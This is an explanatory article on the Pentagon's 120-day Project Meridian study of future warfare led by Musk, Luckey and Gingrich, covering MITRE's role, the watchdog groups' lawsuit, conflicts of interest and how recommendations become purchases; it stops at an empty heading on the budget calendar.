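# Project Meridian: the Pentagon's 120-day study of future warfare led by Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich

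## What the Pentagon commissioned

Project Meridian is a 120-day study of the weapons and technologies the US military will need in future wars. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned it on 30 September 2026, and its findings are due on 28 January 2027. Its co-directors are Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons company Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. The study is for the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

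Most of the argument about the study stems from the fact that SpaceX and Anduril both sell to the Pentagon. Hegseth presents founders like Musk and Luckey as an advantage that America's adversaries lack. Critics object that people who sell weapons should not advise the government on which weapons to buy. Three watchdog groups, Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), Public Citizen and the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), sued on 2 November to halt the work. Their *Complaint* (2026) puts the Pentagon's budget at $1.5 trillion.

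### The announcement

Hegseth announced the study in a "State of the Force" address at Marine Corps Base Quantico in Virginia. He was speaking to service members at pay grades E-6 and O-3, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), a news site's version of the department's press release. An E-6 is an experienced enlisted leader, such as an Army staff sergeant, and an O-3 is a fairly junior officer, such as an Army captain. The Straits Times' *‘No beardos, No weirdos, No wimps’* (2026) reports that hundreds of them attended.

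The speech that announced the study also covered a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, new officer-training programs at five universities, a plan to make domestic bases more self-sufficient, a contest among states to host a huge new base, and an Office of Religious Affairs. The department counts six initiatives in all. In *Reshaping Defense*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Cancian (2026) counts seven, including changes to the management of senior officers.

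Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America’s future wars* that Hegseth told the audience the study was "not about developing new strategies or new policies". It was meant to "identify the domains that we must conquer, and capabilities we must master." In military usage, a capability is the ability to do a particular job, such as finding a submarine or shooting down a missile, and equipment is a means to that. So Hegseth was asking for a list of abilities and a way to get them, and leaving others to decide which wars to prepare for.

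That distinction is less clear than it sounds. If the co-directors conclude that the United States must master fighting near the Moon, and the Pentagon moves money from ships to that effort, the country has made a strategic choice, whatever the document is called.

The time horizon is also odd. Hegseth said the work would concern weapons that "our children and our grandchildren will need in their lifetimes" (Demarest, 2026, *Musk returns to Trump world for Pentagon war study*), but he also wants proposals for starting to develop and deploy them. A good answer for the 2060s may have little in common with one for next year's budget, and the co-directors have four months to produce something that serves both.

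### The memo and the press release

Hegseth set out the task in a memo titled "Project Meridian: The Future of Warfare", addressed to the department's leaders. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, a critical article for The Intercept, found little in its four paragraphs beyond a demand that the United States "dominate" in new domains and new ways of fighting. The press release added a few details about the study's scope and the form of its final report.

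In the memo, as the complaint quotes it, Hegseth asks for enough new capability to give America "overmatch for the 21st century and beyond". Overmatch is military jargon for a lead so wide that an opponent cannot fight on equal terms. Edwards (2026), in *Hegseth Unveils Project Meridian & 5 Other DOW Initiatives*, breaks the assignment into steps:

1. Chart how warfare is likely to change.
2. Find the gaps in critical capabilities, meaning the important things that US forces will need to do and cannot yet do.
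3. Recommend ways to develop, test and field new systems. To field a system is to get it into the hands of troops.

Suppose, for example, that the team expects future enemies to attack air bases with thousands of cheap drones at once. The gap might be the lack of a defense that costs less per shot than the drone it destroys. The team would then have to recommend candidate systems, a way to test them against each other, and a way to buy the winner in quantity. The first two steps are forecasting and analysis, but the third comes close to telling the Pentagon what to buy, and the co-directors' business interests matter most there.

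Edwards reports that the recommendations are also supposed to support the administration's existing 2026 National Security Science and Technology Strategy, which fits Hegseth's remark about not writing new strategies.

#### Where the wars might be

US doctrine usually divides war into five domains: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The department said the study would range "from subterranean depths to the cislunar frontier". Subterranean warfare means fighting in tunnels and bunkers. Cislunar space is the region between the Earth and the Moon, far beyond the orbits of most military satellites. In practice the phrase excludes nothing. Hegseth has not helped the team narrow the subject, so it will have to decide for itself what to leave out.

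#### The five fields

Stanciuc reports that in the memo, Hegseth listed five fields he expects to transform combat: artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, autonomy, biotechnology and directed energy.

Directed-energy weapons damage a target with a beam, usually a laser or high-power microwaves, instead of a projectile. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person steering it. It overlaps heavily with AI, the software that handles recognition and planning, and with robotics, the building of the machines. A drone that finds its own way to a target uses all three. The meaning of biotechnology here is less clear. It could include defenses against engineered diseases, or microbes that make fuel and materials near the front, but neither Edwards nor Stanciuc reports an example from the memo.

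Hegseth's list of fields settled part of the answer before the work began. A team that starts from this list is unlikely to recommend more artillery shells or higher pay for mechanics, even if those turned out to be what the military most lacked. The list ends with "among other critical high-tech areas", which lets the team add fields, but only high-tech ones.

#### What the rest of the military has to do

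Hegseth gave the Joint Staff (the officers who work for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) and every service branch the small duty of being ready to connect their own research on future warfare to the project. This makes sense because the services employ many people who study future war full time, and a team with 120 days cannot redo their work.

The duty is still light, since Edwards's summary of the memo includes no order for the services to change their plans or budgets once the findings arrive.

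#### What comes out, and when

The study is due to produce an unclassified report, which the department says it will release to the public, and a classified annex. The split is normal for this kind of subject, but it means that outsiders may not see the most specific advice. If the public report recommended "more low-cost interceptors," for example, readers could learn little about whether a co-director's company stood to gain. Readers with clearance might learn much more from performance figures and named programs in the annex. Nobody outside the project knows yet which material will be classified.

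The study's deadline is 28 January 2027, which is 120 calendar days after 30 September 2026. On 5 December 2026 the study reached day 66, a little past halfway.

### The people in charge

Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla. In 2025 he worked for the administration on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting drive, then left and fell out publicly with President Trump. The two have since reconciled, and Demarest describes the study as Musk's first official role advising the administration since the feud.

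Palmer Luckey became known for helping create the Oculus virtual-reality headset. Fortune (2024) calls him "an ardent Trump backer". He helped found Anduril in 2017 to build artificial intelligence into new kinds of weapons, according to an opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams. The company now supplies the Pentagon with jammers, interceptors, rocket motors and drones that fly alongside crewed jets.

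Newt Gingrich, a Georgia Republican, was Speaker of the House from 1995 to 1999. Musk and Luckey come from technology companies.

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is above the co-directors and responsible for the study. He is a former Uber executive (Nguyen, 2026, *Pete Hegseth’s Pentagon AI bro squad includes a former Uber executive*). In December 2025, months before the study began, he told reporters that he would like to see "five more Andurils and Palantirs and SpaceXs" flourish. Luckey founded Anduril and Musk runs SpaceX; Palantir is a data-analysis company that also sells to the military. Michael's view is respectable, and plenty of people who worry about the slowness of the big traditional contractors share it, but it makes him unlikely to push back if the findings lean toward firms of that kind.

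### MITRE's part in the work

In his memo, Hegseth told Michael to commission the project through a partner organization, which he did not name. Two days later, on 2 October, the nonprofit MITRE announced that it would lead the effort, as The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026) recounts. The Pentagon said that a center run by MITRE would manage the study and write the final report.

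MITRE grew out of a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958 to work on the computerized air defense of North America. It mainly runs federally funded research and development centers, which the government pays for and outside organizations operate, and it makes no weapons.

A government agency sponsors a federally funded center for years to meet a long-term need for technical expertise that it cannot easily hire or buy. The center gets unusual access, including to sensitive government data and the trade secrets of companies that sell to the government. In return, federal purchasing rules require it to work objectively and independently, to stay free of organizational conflicts of interest (other business that could bias its advice or give it an unfair edge in bidding), and not to use its access to compete with private firms. An ordinary consultant might advise the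 Air Force on a radar and later help a radar company bid for the contract, which a federally funded center is not supposed to do.

This makes MITRE a sensible choice to manage a study whose leaders include two company founders. Before the lawsuit, a Pentagon spokesperson told NPR that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations and applied safeguards against conflicts of interest. The Pentagon did not tell NPR in what legal capacity Musk and Luckey serve.

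There are two reasons for caution. MITRE depends on government money, so it is much more independent of the arms industry than of the Pentagon, and the arrangement offers little protection if Hegseth and Michael want a particular answer. MITRE also has opinions of its own. Edwards (2026) reports in *Mark Peters on Realigning S&T Orgs With National Missions* that Peters, its chief executive, has argued for reorganizing American science and technology around specific national problems, which is roughly the study's own outlook.

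The bigger difficulty is that public descriptions of who is in charge conflict. Hegseth said that Musk, Luckey and Gingrich would direct the study, while MITRE said that it would lead it. The department's spokesperson said that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and recommendations, which leaves the three directors' role unclear. They may choose the questions for MITRE's staff to answer, or they and the other members may reach the conclusions in meetings and have MITRE write them up. The report would look the same from outside either way, but MITRE's rules on independence would matter much more in the first case.

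Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, thinks the Pentagon and MITRE are presenting the panel as "some kind of contractor-like service" when the memo describes something else (Obis, 2026, *Pentagon Sued Over Its Project Meridian Advisory Committee*, Federal News Network). Amey represents one side of a lawsuit and is making a legal point, but it raises a fair factual question that the department could answer briefly.

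### Members, meetings and the lawsuit

Hegseth promised a team of "top technologists, innovators, business leaders, policy makers, and national security experts" alongside the co-directors. Obis names three of its members: Safra Catz, executive vice chair of the board of the software company Oracle; Rick Smith, chief executive of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras; and Bob Smith, a board member of the defense and engineering contractor Parsons.

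The watchdog groups count 21 members and say that 19 work in the private sector. That seems at odds with the department's description of a team of academic, policy and industry experts, though the groups may have counted private universities and think tanks as private sector. POGO asked Hegseth and Michael for a seat on the panel in the autumn but got no reply, according to Amey.

The panel first met on 30 September, the day of the announcement, and again on 1 October, both times behind closed doors. When the plaintiffs sued a month later, they cited "at least two meetings". They may well have missed others, since one of their complaints is that the Pentagon published no notices. The department has promised a public report at the end of the study but is under much less pressure to disclose its work before then. Most of what outsiders have learned since early October has come from the lawsuit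 and related reporting.

The suit rests on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires openness and balance when outside groups advise federal agencies. The Dispute Index found no public response from the department as of 3 November. Ten days later, Terrill (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance* that the groups were still arguing that defense executives should not be shaping the military's priorities.

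They want the court to set aside Hegseth's memo, stop the project until it complies with the act, and forbid the Pentagon to accept or act on any recommendations in the meantime. If a judge grants just the last request before 28 January, the Pentagon would be unable to accept the recommendations even if the co-directors finished on time.

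## The department's case for putting company founders in charge

Hegseth's argument for his choice of co-directors starts with a comparison between America and its rivals. At Quantico he said the study would draw on "a unique source of American advantage, one our adversaries do not have", meaning the country's innovators, senior leaders and technologists. Demarest quotes him calling them "big thinkers and doers who will forecast the creative solution for tomorrow's conflicts".

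Taken literally, this is wrong, because China has plenty of innovators, and the Chinese company DJI makes most of the world's small civilian drones. A more generous reading is that American founders can raise private money and build things no ministry asked for, and that a government that listens to them will learn things it could not learn by giving orders. That reading is plausible and worth testing properly.

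Hegseth also strengthens his case by saying the study is about capabilities, not strategy or policy. A rocket builder may know a lot about which machines will be possible in ten years, despite having no special standing to say whether the United States should defend Taiwan. According to Business Standard's *What Project Meridian, led by Musk and Palmer Luckey, means for US* (2026), the Pentagon's press release describes the goal as "absolute technological dominance on the next-generation battlefield", which would make Musk and Luckey obvious candidates for the job.

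### The full argument

What Hegseth said at Quantico is closer to a slogan than an argument, but it isn't hard to fill in the rest. A defender could put it like this:

- Commercial companies now hold much of the knowledge that matters for future weapons, especially in AI, rockets and drones.
- People who have built such things can judge what is feasible, and what it will cost, better than officials who have only bought them.
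- The service branches and the established contractors protect the programs they already have, so they are the wrong people to ask about replacements.
- A short deadline forces a panel to choose, whereas a long one gives everybody time to add a favorite program to the list.
- A public report lets outsiders check the result, so nobody has to take the founders' word for it.

Hegseth has said something close to the claim about commercial knowledge, and he has complained about the Pentagon's bureaucracy for at least a year. Michael's wish for "five more" companies like Anduril and SpaceX suggests a similar view, though he was talking about the industrial base in general. Hegseth only implies the claim about builders' judgment when he praises "doers". The department announced the deadline and the public report, but the reasons given for them here are additions to complete the argument.

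Michael's remark also doesn't fit the appointments well. Someone who wanted five more SpaceXs might seek advice from the founders of small companies that hope to become one, rather than from Musk, who runs the existing SpaceX and would have to compete with them.

### The complaint about the old system

The best-supported part of the case is that the Pentagon has been slow to buy new technology and hard for new companies to sell to. Even Common Dreams, in an article critical of Luckey and Anduril, concedes that major Pentagon contracts had long favored big firms, which had lawyers and knew how to handle government paperwork, and often shut startups out. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army for refusing to consider it for a large data-processing contract. Palantir won, which made later Pentagon awards possible.

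Hegseth made the same complaint in a speech at the National War College on 7 November 2025. He described the Pentagon's bureaucracy as an adversary comparable to China or Russia, according to Wichita Liberty's *Pentagon Transformation*, a summary its author prepared with the help of an AI model. He also canceled the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, through which the military approved its requirements, the official statements of what a weapon must be able to do, written before anyone buys it. Hegseth said the process took 300 days just to approve documents.

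Analysts outside the administration have made similar criticisms. In March 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published a report on "software-defined warfare" that criticized how the United States buys military technology, Axios' *Future of Defense* newsletter noted. The newsletter also carried a warning that America will have "lost the game" if China fields hypersonic weapons while American companies are still chasing small-business research grants.

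MITRE, which manages the study, largely agrees. Its *Innovation at Warfighting Speed* (2026) describes innovators as people who "move fast and break things", and blames compliance requirements and exhaustive procurement processes for stifling them. It welcomes the Pentagon's shift toward "speed and execution". MITRE may well be right, but the co-directors are unlikely to hear much defense of the old rules from it.

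The complaint has real support, but it justifies less than Hegseth needs. Palantir wanted the Army to consider its product, and a court agreed that the Army should have. If newcomers have been shut out, the natural remedy is to let them compete. It doesn't follow that they should help decide what companies compete to build. Hegseth had also abolished the slow requirements process almost eleven months before he commissioned the study, so its slowness can't be the main reason for going around the system now. He would have to argue that the people who remain in it are still too attached to old programs.

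SpaceX is no longer much of an outsider. Demarest calls it the backbone of America's national-security launches, and a company in that position has existing programs to protect, just as a builder of aircraft carriers does.

### What the co-directors have said

Musk, Luckey and Gingrich had all publicly expressed views on weapons before Hegseth picked them. The statements below give some idea of what each man brings to the study, though none of them is about the study itself.

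In posts on X in November 2024, Musk criticized the F-35, the crewed fighter jet that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps all fly. He argued that the design went wrong at the requirements stage because the military asked one aircraft to be too many things to too many people. He also said that drones had made crewed fighters obsolete.

Musk's complaint about requirements is an engineer's judgment about what happens to a design when three customers each want something different, and his experience makes it worth considering. The claim that crewed fighters are obsolete is a forecast about war, and whether it is right depends on how well drones work when an enemy jams their radio links, how far they can fly, and how much commanders will trust them. Luckey's company, Anduril, seems to expect crewed jets to remain in use, since it makes drones to fly alongside them.

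While introducing Hegseth at SpaceX's Texas site, Musk told the crowd that the company's team had built a city there "out of nothing" and turned it into a huge system for making rockets, according to the transcript in the U.S. Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*.

Luckey has said that "there's no moral high ground in using inferior technology", which Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey*, takes as a challenge to the usual debate about AI in defense. Anduril's business model is a fair guide to his views on how the military should buy weapons. Traditional contractors often develop a weapon at the government's expense and collect a fee on top of their costs, which gives them little reason to hurry or economize. Anduril prefers to pay for development itself and then sell the finished product. Its investors lose money if the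 product fails, which is a good reason to take Luckey seriously on cost.

His line about inferior technology is less helpful, because hardly anyone wants troops to have worse equipment. The hard part is deciding which technology will be better in a future war. Better equipment also doesn't decide every war. The Taliban won in Afghanistan against forces with far better technology.

Gingrich's experience is in policy. He long ago described himself as a hawk, but a cheap one, meaning that he favored a strong military but disliked overpaying for it. Business Standard notes that he served on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders, in 2020. He also has some forecasting experience. In 1999, two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a national security commission on which he served warned that Americans would probably die on American soil, possibly in large numbers.

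### Support from outside the department

Few people outside the administration have argued publicly for putting these men in charge. SmokingJoe (2026), in *War Secretary Pete Hegseth has named @elonmusk to co-lead Project Meridian*, reposted one such argument on the conservative forum Free Republic. DodgeDesigner, the X user who made it, wrote that Musk "has repeatedly solved engineering challenges others considered impossible" and belongs on the hardest national problems. DodgeDesigner is a fan of Musk, but makes the claim about builders' judgment more directly than Hegseth did. SpaceX did learn to land and reuse its boosters when much of the launch industry doubted it was worth trying.

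Support from Congress is less clear. Cancian found bipartisan backing for some of Hegseth's initiatives and opposition to others, but this doesn't show support for the study, let alone its co-directors.

### How far building experience helps with forecasting

Hegseth used the word "forecast" for the co-directors' task, and a forecast of warfare has several parts. For example, the study is supposed to cover the space between the Earth and the Moon. Deciding whether the United States should put surveillance satellites there requires estimates of what they would cost to launch and run, and how soon a company could build them. Musk knows this subject very well, probably better than anyone in the Pentagon, and an official who had only read contractors' bids could easily give an estimate several times too high or too low.

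Somebody also has to judge whether China would choose to fight there, what it would hope to gain, and whether the same money would do more good in the Pacific. Running a rocket company doesn't help much with these questions. Intelligence analysts and regional specialists are better placed to answer them, though they are often wrong too.

Unlike gravity, an enemy also changes its behavior in response to what you build, which is one reason success with rockets is an imperfect guide to success in war. A founder might be right that a factory can make an interceptor for a tenth of today's price, and the Pentagon might still end up with interceptors that can't catch the next generation of drones. Luckey has the stronger claim on this point, because a company that sells jammers and interceptors has to keep up with opponents who adapt. But that experience teaches a company about the next countermeasure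 and much less about the wars that today's children will fight.

Builders can misjudge dates as well. In 2016 Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of the following year, and it didn't. The optimism that leads people to start rocket companies may make them worse at estimating when something will be ready, so it is sensible to trust founders more on whether something can work than on how long it will take.

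None of the three co-directors has served in the military, as Alaska Native News' *‘Best Minds’?* (2026) points out. That doesn't disqualify them, since civilians have contributed plenty to military thinking and other members of the team may fill the gap. But a soldier who has used drones in the field, and tried to charge their batteries in freezing mud, knows things about them that their designer may not.

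Hegseth seems to understand this, because in the same speech he chose a pair to direct the Pentagon's office for uncrewed systems: Owen West, who heads the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who graduated from the Navy's test pilot school. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* describes the arrangement as a partnership between a chief executive and a chief operating officer. A similar pairing at the top of the study would have made the case for the founders much stronger.

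The hijackers in the attack that Gingrich's commission foresaw used knives and airliners. A panel that looked only at high-tech fields, as Hegseth's list encourages this one to do, would have had little reason to think of such weapons.

The arguments about the deadline and the public report are weaker than the one about expertise. A short deadline forces choices, but people in a hurry tend to choose what they already know, so it also makes any blind spots the members have worse. The public report will come out after the choices are made. Outsiders will be able to check its reasoning, but if the team considered a cheaper option in a closed meeting in October and dropped it, the team can leave that out of the report.

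### The department's answer on conflicts of interest

In response to concerns about conflicts of interest, the Pentagon points to MITRE's responsibility for the analysis and to its safeguards. Musk's and Luckey's companies did not respond to NPR's questions about potential conflicts, according to The Dispute Index.

MITRE (2026) advertises its "freedom from commercial conflicts", which it credits with helping organizations that normally compete to work together. That freedom doesn't extend to Musk and Luckey, who still have their companies. In its short answer to NPR, the Pentagon didn't explain what the safeguards require of them.

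The answer also weakens the rest of the case, because Hegseth's reason for appointing founders is that their judgment is unusually good. If MITRE's analysts reach the conclusions, the founders' conflicts of interest matter less, but so does their expertise, and it is hard to see why they needed to be in charge. The country gets the benefit Hegseth promised if the founders decide what goes into the report, but then the conflict of interest remains.

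Hegseth made Musk and Luckey co-directors, but the study could get much of the value of their experience by using them as expert witnesses. MITRE's analysts could question them closely about cost and feasibility, the subjects they know best, and leave the choice of priorities to people with nothing to sell.

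## The objection that the co-directors could profit from their own advice

Musk and Luckey both lead companies that sell to the Pentagon, and both are now helping to decide what it needs. The objection holds even if both men are honest, because an honest person in that position can still give bad advice or gain an unfair advantage over competitors.

Isabel Munilla, interim executive director of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), made the objection on 2 November, the day the watchdog groups sued. In POGO's *New Lawsuit Challenges Hegseth’s Illegal ‘Future of Warfare’ Committee*, she said the government should not outsource its vision of future warfare to "a panel dominated by individuals that stand to profit from it". Two weeks later, in POGO's *Watchdogs Seek Ruling to Halt Pentagon Panel Stacked with Defense Industry Insiders*, CREW president Donald Sherman said the study could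 secretly advise the department to "give a ton of money to the defense contractors behind it". Obis reports that Musk's SpaceX has received more than $8 billion in defense contracts in 2026 alone.

Named critics outside the three groups that sued are harder to find. Turse wrote that the study puts weapons merchants in charge of planning the military's future, but the former defense officials he interviewed spoke anonymously. One asked how the Pentagon would "plan for future wars when they didn't plan for the current one", referring to the war with Iran. That former official was questioning Hegseth's competence more than anyone's shareholdings.

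The groups have also opposed Musk before. CREW and Public Citizen both went to court over DOGE under the same advisory committee law, according to Lawfare, a legal-affairs site. This probably reflects both a consistent principle and a standing quarrel with him. Their argument doesn't depend on their motives, though, and it raises several concerns that call for different remedies.

### Advice that favors what the founders sell

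Suppose Luckey believes that AI will decide future wars. He helped found a company on something like that belief, so he would presumably give the same advice if he sold all his shares. In that case money hasn't distorted his judgment, and Hegseth has simply picked an adviser whose opinions and financial interests happen to align.

If the belief is wrong, Luckey has unusually strong reasons not to notice. If AI-guided drones performed badly in a trial in heavy rain, a professor who had predicted otherwise would be slightly embarrassed, but Anduril could lose a lot of money. Most people in Luckey's place would look hard for flaws in the trial and think they were being rigorous.

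Experience can have the same effect even when no money is involved. Someone who launches rockets for a living may think the best way to track enemy missiles is with a few hundred more satellites, while a radar engineer might think of radars. Musk could be right about the satellites, but a panel he directs is likely to think of them first and examine the alternatives less closely.

Disclosure, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, helps less than usual here because most readers already know that Musk runs SpaceX and that Luckey co-founded Anduril. It would be more useful for their private investments in other companies and for the panel's less famous members. Even then, a reader who knows that an adviser owns shares in a laser company can't tell how much to discount the adviser's enthusiasm for lasers.

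#### Whether the other members balance the founders

Musk and Luckey are only two members of a larger team, but CREW, Public Citizen and POGO say in their complaint that more than a dozen of the others also have substantial financial interests in the recommendations. The groups also say the team has "no countervailing voices" to weigh the public risks and costs of relying on AI and other new technologies in war.

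The panel may be less united than that count suggests. Safra Catz of Oracle has no obvious reason to want money moved from software to rockets, and would be well placed to object if Musk proposed it. Members with competing interests can challenge each other's advice on how to divide a budget, but they are much less likely to challenge a recommendation to spend more on technology overall, since that could benefit nearly all of them.

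In a 2021 ruling quoted in the complaint, an appeals court said Congress regulated advisory committees partly to prevent "improper or one-sided influence". The word "one-sided" is important here because a panel can be one-sided even when every member is sincere and follows every rule.

POGO proposes a fairly modest remedy. Munilla wants the panel to follow the law and add independent members who represent the public interest, and POGO's Scott Amey told Obis that the ideal outcome would be to "slow it down". The complaint cites the expertise of William Hartung, a POGO analyst who has written three books on defense contracting. One such person could not outvote 21 others, but he could ask during meetings what a proposal would cost and who would get the money, and publish a dissent if he didn't like the answer.

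POGO has its own outlook too. It began in 1981 as the Project on Military Procurement and exposed the Pentagon's $436 hammers and $7,600 coffee makers, so it tends to expect waste. Luckey also dislikes the old purchasing system that produced those scandals, so he and Hartung might agree on more than either would expect.

#### What Public Citizen predicts

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, expects Musk and Luckey to recommend "more spending, much more spending, on more AI-enabled weaponry", which he says would make the world more dangerous and "starve funding for domestic and human needs".

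Weissman's objection combines a complaint about AI weapons with a complaint about conflicts of interest. Public Citizen works on the risks of AI weapons and thinks the Pentagon overestimates how well they will perform, so he would presumably dislike the same recommendation from retired generals who owned no shares. The conflict of interest should also bother people who disagree with him about the weapons, because someone who wants the military to have a million drones also wants it to buy good ones at a fair price.

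If Weissman's prediction came true, that would also be weak evidence of self-dealing, because almost any panel given Hegseth's list of fields would recommend more such weapons. It would be more suspicious if the report described a need so precisely that only one company could meet it.

#### Whether later competition solves the problem

The co-directors can't award contracts. If the study recommends a new kind of interceptor, the Pentagon will still have to decide whether to buy it, and it can invite every qualified company to bid. This is a good reply to the simplest version of the objection, that Musk's recommendations would by themselves send money to SpaceX.

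That reply is weaker against the more likely version of the objection. If the study recommends putting interceptors in orbit and replacing them every few years, any company that built them would need a great many cheap launches. SpaceX could win a large share of that work fairly, with the lowest price and the best safety record, and a losing bidder would have no grounds for complaint. But the advice would already have helped SpaceX before the competition opened, when the Pentagon chose to put interceptors in orbit rather than on ships.

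Competition can stop the Pentagon from overpaying for a system it has already chosen, but it does little to test whether the Pentagon chose the right one. That requires comparing the orbital system with the ships before the bidding starts. MITRE could usefully make that comparison, provided that the co-directors don't decide which options it compares.

### Learning what other bidders don't know

A co-director doesn't have to influence a single recommendation to gain from the study. He might gain just by listening.

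To advise well, the panel needs to know what the military can't do today and what it is already working on. Some of that information would be valuable to any company that sells weapons. For example, an officer might explain that the Navy has no good defense against a certain kind of underwater drone, or a laboratory might present disappointing test results for a sensor that a competitor of Anduril makes. Nobody would be doing anything wrong, since the panel would give worse advice without this information.

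After the study, Luckey goes back to Anduril and has to decide which products to develop. He could profit just from knowing that one project is more promising than it looked a month earlier, even if he never copies a document or repeats a secret. He can't choose to forget that when he makes the decision.

Early knowledge of what the Pentagon will want matters more for Anduril than it would for a traditional contractor. Anduril pays for its own development, so its biggest risk is building something nobody orders, and such knowledge reduces that risk.

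Outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is while the panel meets in private, because it depends on what the co-directors see. The watchdog groups say Hegseth's memo contains no provisions on conflicts of interest. The Pentagon has said MITRE applies safeguards, and sensible ones would greatly reduce the problem. For instance, MITRE's staff could remove company names from test results or keep Luckey out of a session on products that compete with his.

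Publishing the unclassified report will also partly remedy the problem, because every company will be able to read about the broad needs it identifies. Musk and Luckey will have had a head start of about four months, which is short when a new weapon often takes years to develop. But competitors probably worry most about exposing their own information, and publication won't make up for that. If Anduril learns why a competitor's sensor failed, the competitor gets nothing in return from the report.

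Good records would help more. On 16 November the groups asked the court to halt the study and to make the Pentagon preserve everything the study produces. They had already complained that they saw no indication the project was keeping records of its work. If a company lost a contract to Anduril in 2028 and suspected that Luckey had seen its test results, a list of who attended which briefing could settle the matter. Without one, neither side may ever be able to prove its case.

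### Officials who hesitate to say no

The defense that Musk and Luckey are only advisers is correct but incomplete. They can't order an admiral to cancel a ship, and Hegseth can reject their report. Those limits would be quite reassuring if this were an ordinary advisory panel.

But a civilian in charge of a missile program, for example, might have to evaluate a recommendation she thinks is bad. She knows that Hegseth chose the co-directors and announced them in a major speech, that Michael oversaw the work, and that Musk is, in Sherman's words, "the president's largest political benefactor". Even if nobody threatens her, she can see that she might lose a promotion by objecting and that it is safer to politely suggest further study, which carries no risk for her.

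She might also defer for a good reason, because Musk knows far more about rockets than she does. But outsiders, and perhaps even she herself, can't tell whether she is respecting his expertise or fearing his influence.

The military depends on SpaceX for launches, which makes it even harder for officials to reject Musk's advice. An official who does so may have to ask SpaceX for a favor the next month, such as moving up a satellite launch.

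Members of Congress raised related concerns in 2025, more than a year before the study existed. That February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Duckworth, both Democrats, wrote to Troy Meink, Trump's nominee for Air Force secretary, about his ties to SpaceX. The Air Force secretary oversees the Space Force, which buys launches from SpaceX, so the senators had reason to ask how independent he would be. The Senate later confirmed him. In April, House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about Musk's role in the government, which was different then.

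The watchdog groups also describe pressure on the study's members to please the Pentagon. They told the court that the members are "materially invested in staying in the DoD's good graces" because their companies need its money. Musk is hard for the Pentagon to refuse, and officials may be afraid of him, but an executive whose company depends on one large Pentagon contract is in a much weaker position. That executive may be reluctant to tell Hegseth that one of his five favorite technologies doesn't work.

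The Pentagon could reduce both kinds of pressure by having someone outside Hegseth's chain of command review the recommendations. A reviewer who didn't need a promotion from Hegseth or a launch from Musk would be freer to say that a proposal was bad.

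## The doubt that a 120-day study will change what the military buys

The Pentagon might not act on the study. Hegseth and the watchdog groups both assume that it will, though they disagree about nearly everything else to do with the study. A recommendation, whether brilliant or self-serving, can have no effect because the services keep buying what they bought the year before.

Mark Cancian comes close to this view in his October analysis, writing in the summary that Hegseth's initiatives "all face a long process". He was judging the program as a whole, and it would be unfair to quote him as predicting that this study will fail. He lists drone acquisition, "legacy" systems, supply chains, officer commissioning, the management of senior officers and base operations there, but not the study.

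His point still applies to the study, which also faces a step that the other initiatives don't. Hegseth can order people to start planning a new command or base, but a report only gives advice, so someone has to turn it into an order before the long process begins.

### How a recommendation becomes a weapon

If the co-directors recommended a cheap interceptor to protect air bases from drone swarms, quite a few people would have to agree before the Pentagon could buy it.

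The military starts by writing a requirement, which means deciding how far the interceptor must fly, how many drones it must stop at once, and how much each shot may cost. Hegseth has abolished the slow joint process for approving requirements. But if the Air Force wants an interceptor that covers a whole runway and the Marines want one that fits on a small truck, someone still has to choose between them or pay for both.

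Hegseth's reforms may make that choice easier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth* reports that he promised in a November 2025 speech at the National War College to overhaul how the department defines requirements, manages purchases and tests new systems. His goal was speed, a word he used more than 25 times in an hour. *Hegseth Pushes Weapons of War Acquisition Revolution*, from the opinion site Liberty Nation, describes his plan to buy commercial products first, even when they don't meet every requirement. The Air Force might then accept an interceptor with four-fifths of the range it wanted because a factory is already making it, which will often be a sensible compromise.

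Next, the interceptor needs a place in the president's budget request to Congress. It competes for money with pay, fuel, ships and every other weapon. A service that would have to cut something else to fund it has a reason to ask for further study.

Congress then passes an authorization act, which sets policy and approves programs, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. In 2026, lawmakers backed some of the administration's spending plans and pushed back on others, as McDougall (2026) explains in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 defense budget*. In *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill, the committee's Republicans describe moving nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money into regular annual funding.

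After that, the Pentagon signs a contract, the company builds prototypes, and the military tests them. The designers may then have to rework the interceptor. If it passes, a factory has to produce it in quantity and troops have to learn to use it.

How long all this takes depends heavily on the weapon. Hegseth has said he wants to do in one year what now takes three to eight. The war with Iran has used up hundreds of expensive interceptors, and experts cited in the Associated Press' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* (2026) say contractors will need at least three years to restock the key weapons used heavily in the war. Those weapons already have finished designs, working factories and trained crews, so a new missile of similar complexity would presumably take longer. A simple drone made mostly of commercial parts could be much quicker.

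The reforms also need time. Axios warned in its newsletter that "none of these changes happen overnight" and wondered how ordinary officials deep inside the Pentagon would digest them. That caution seems right, because a speech won't change the habits of an official who has spent twenty years learning that a missing signature can end a career.

### The budget calendar

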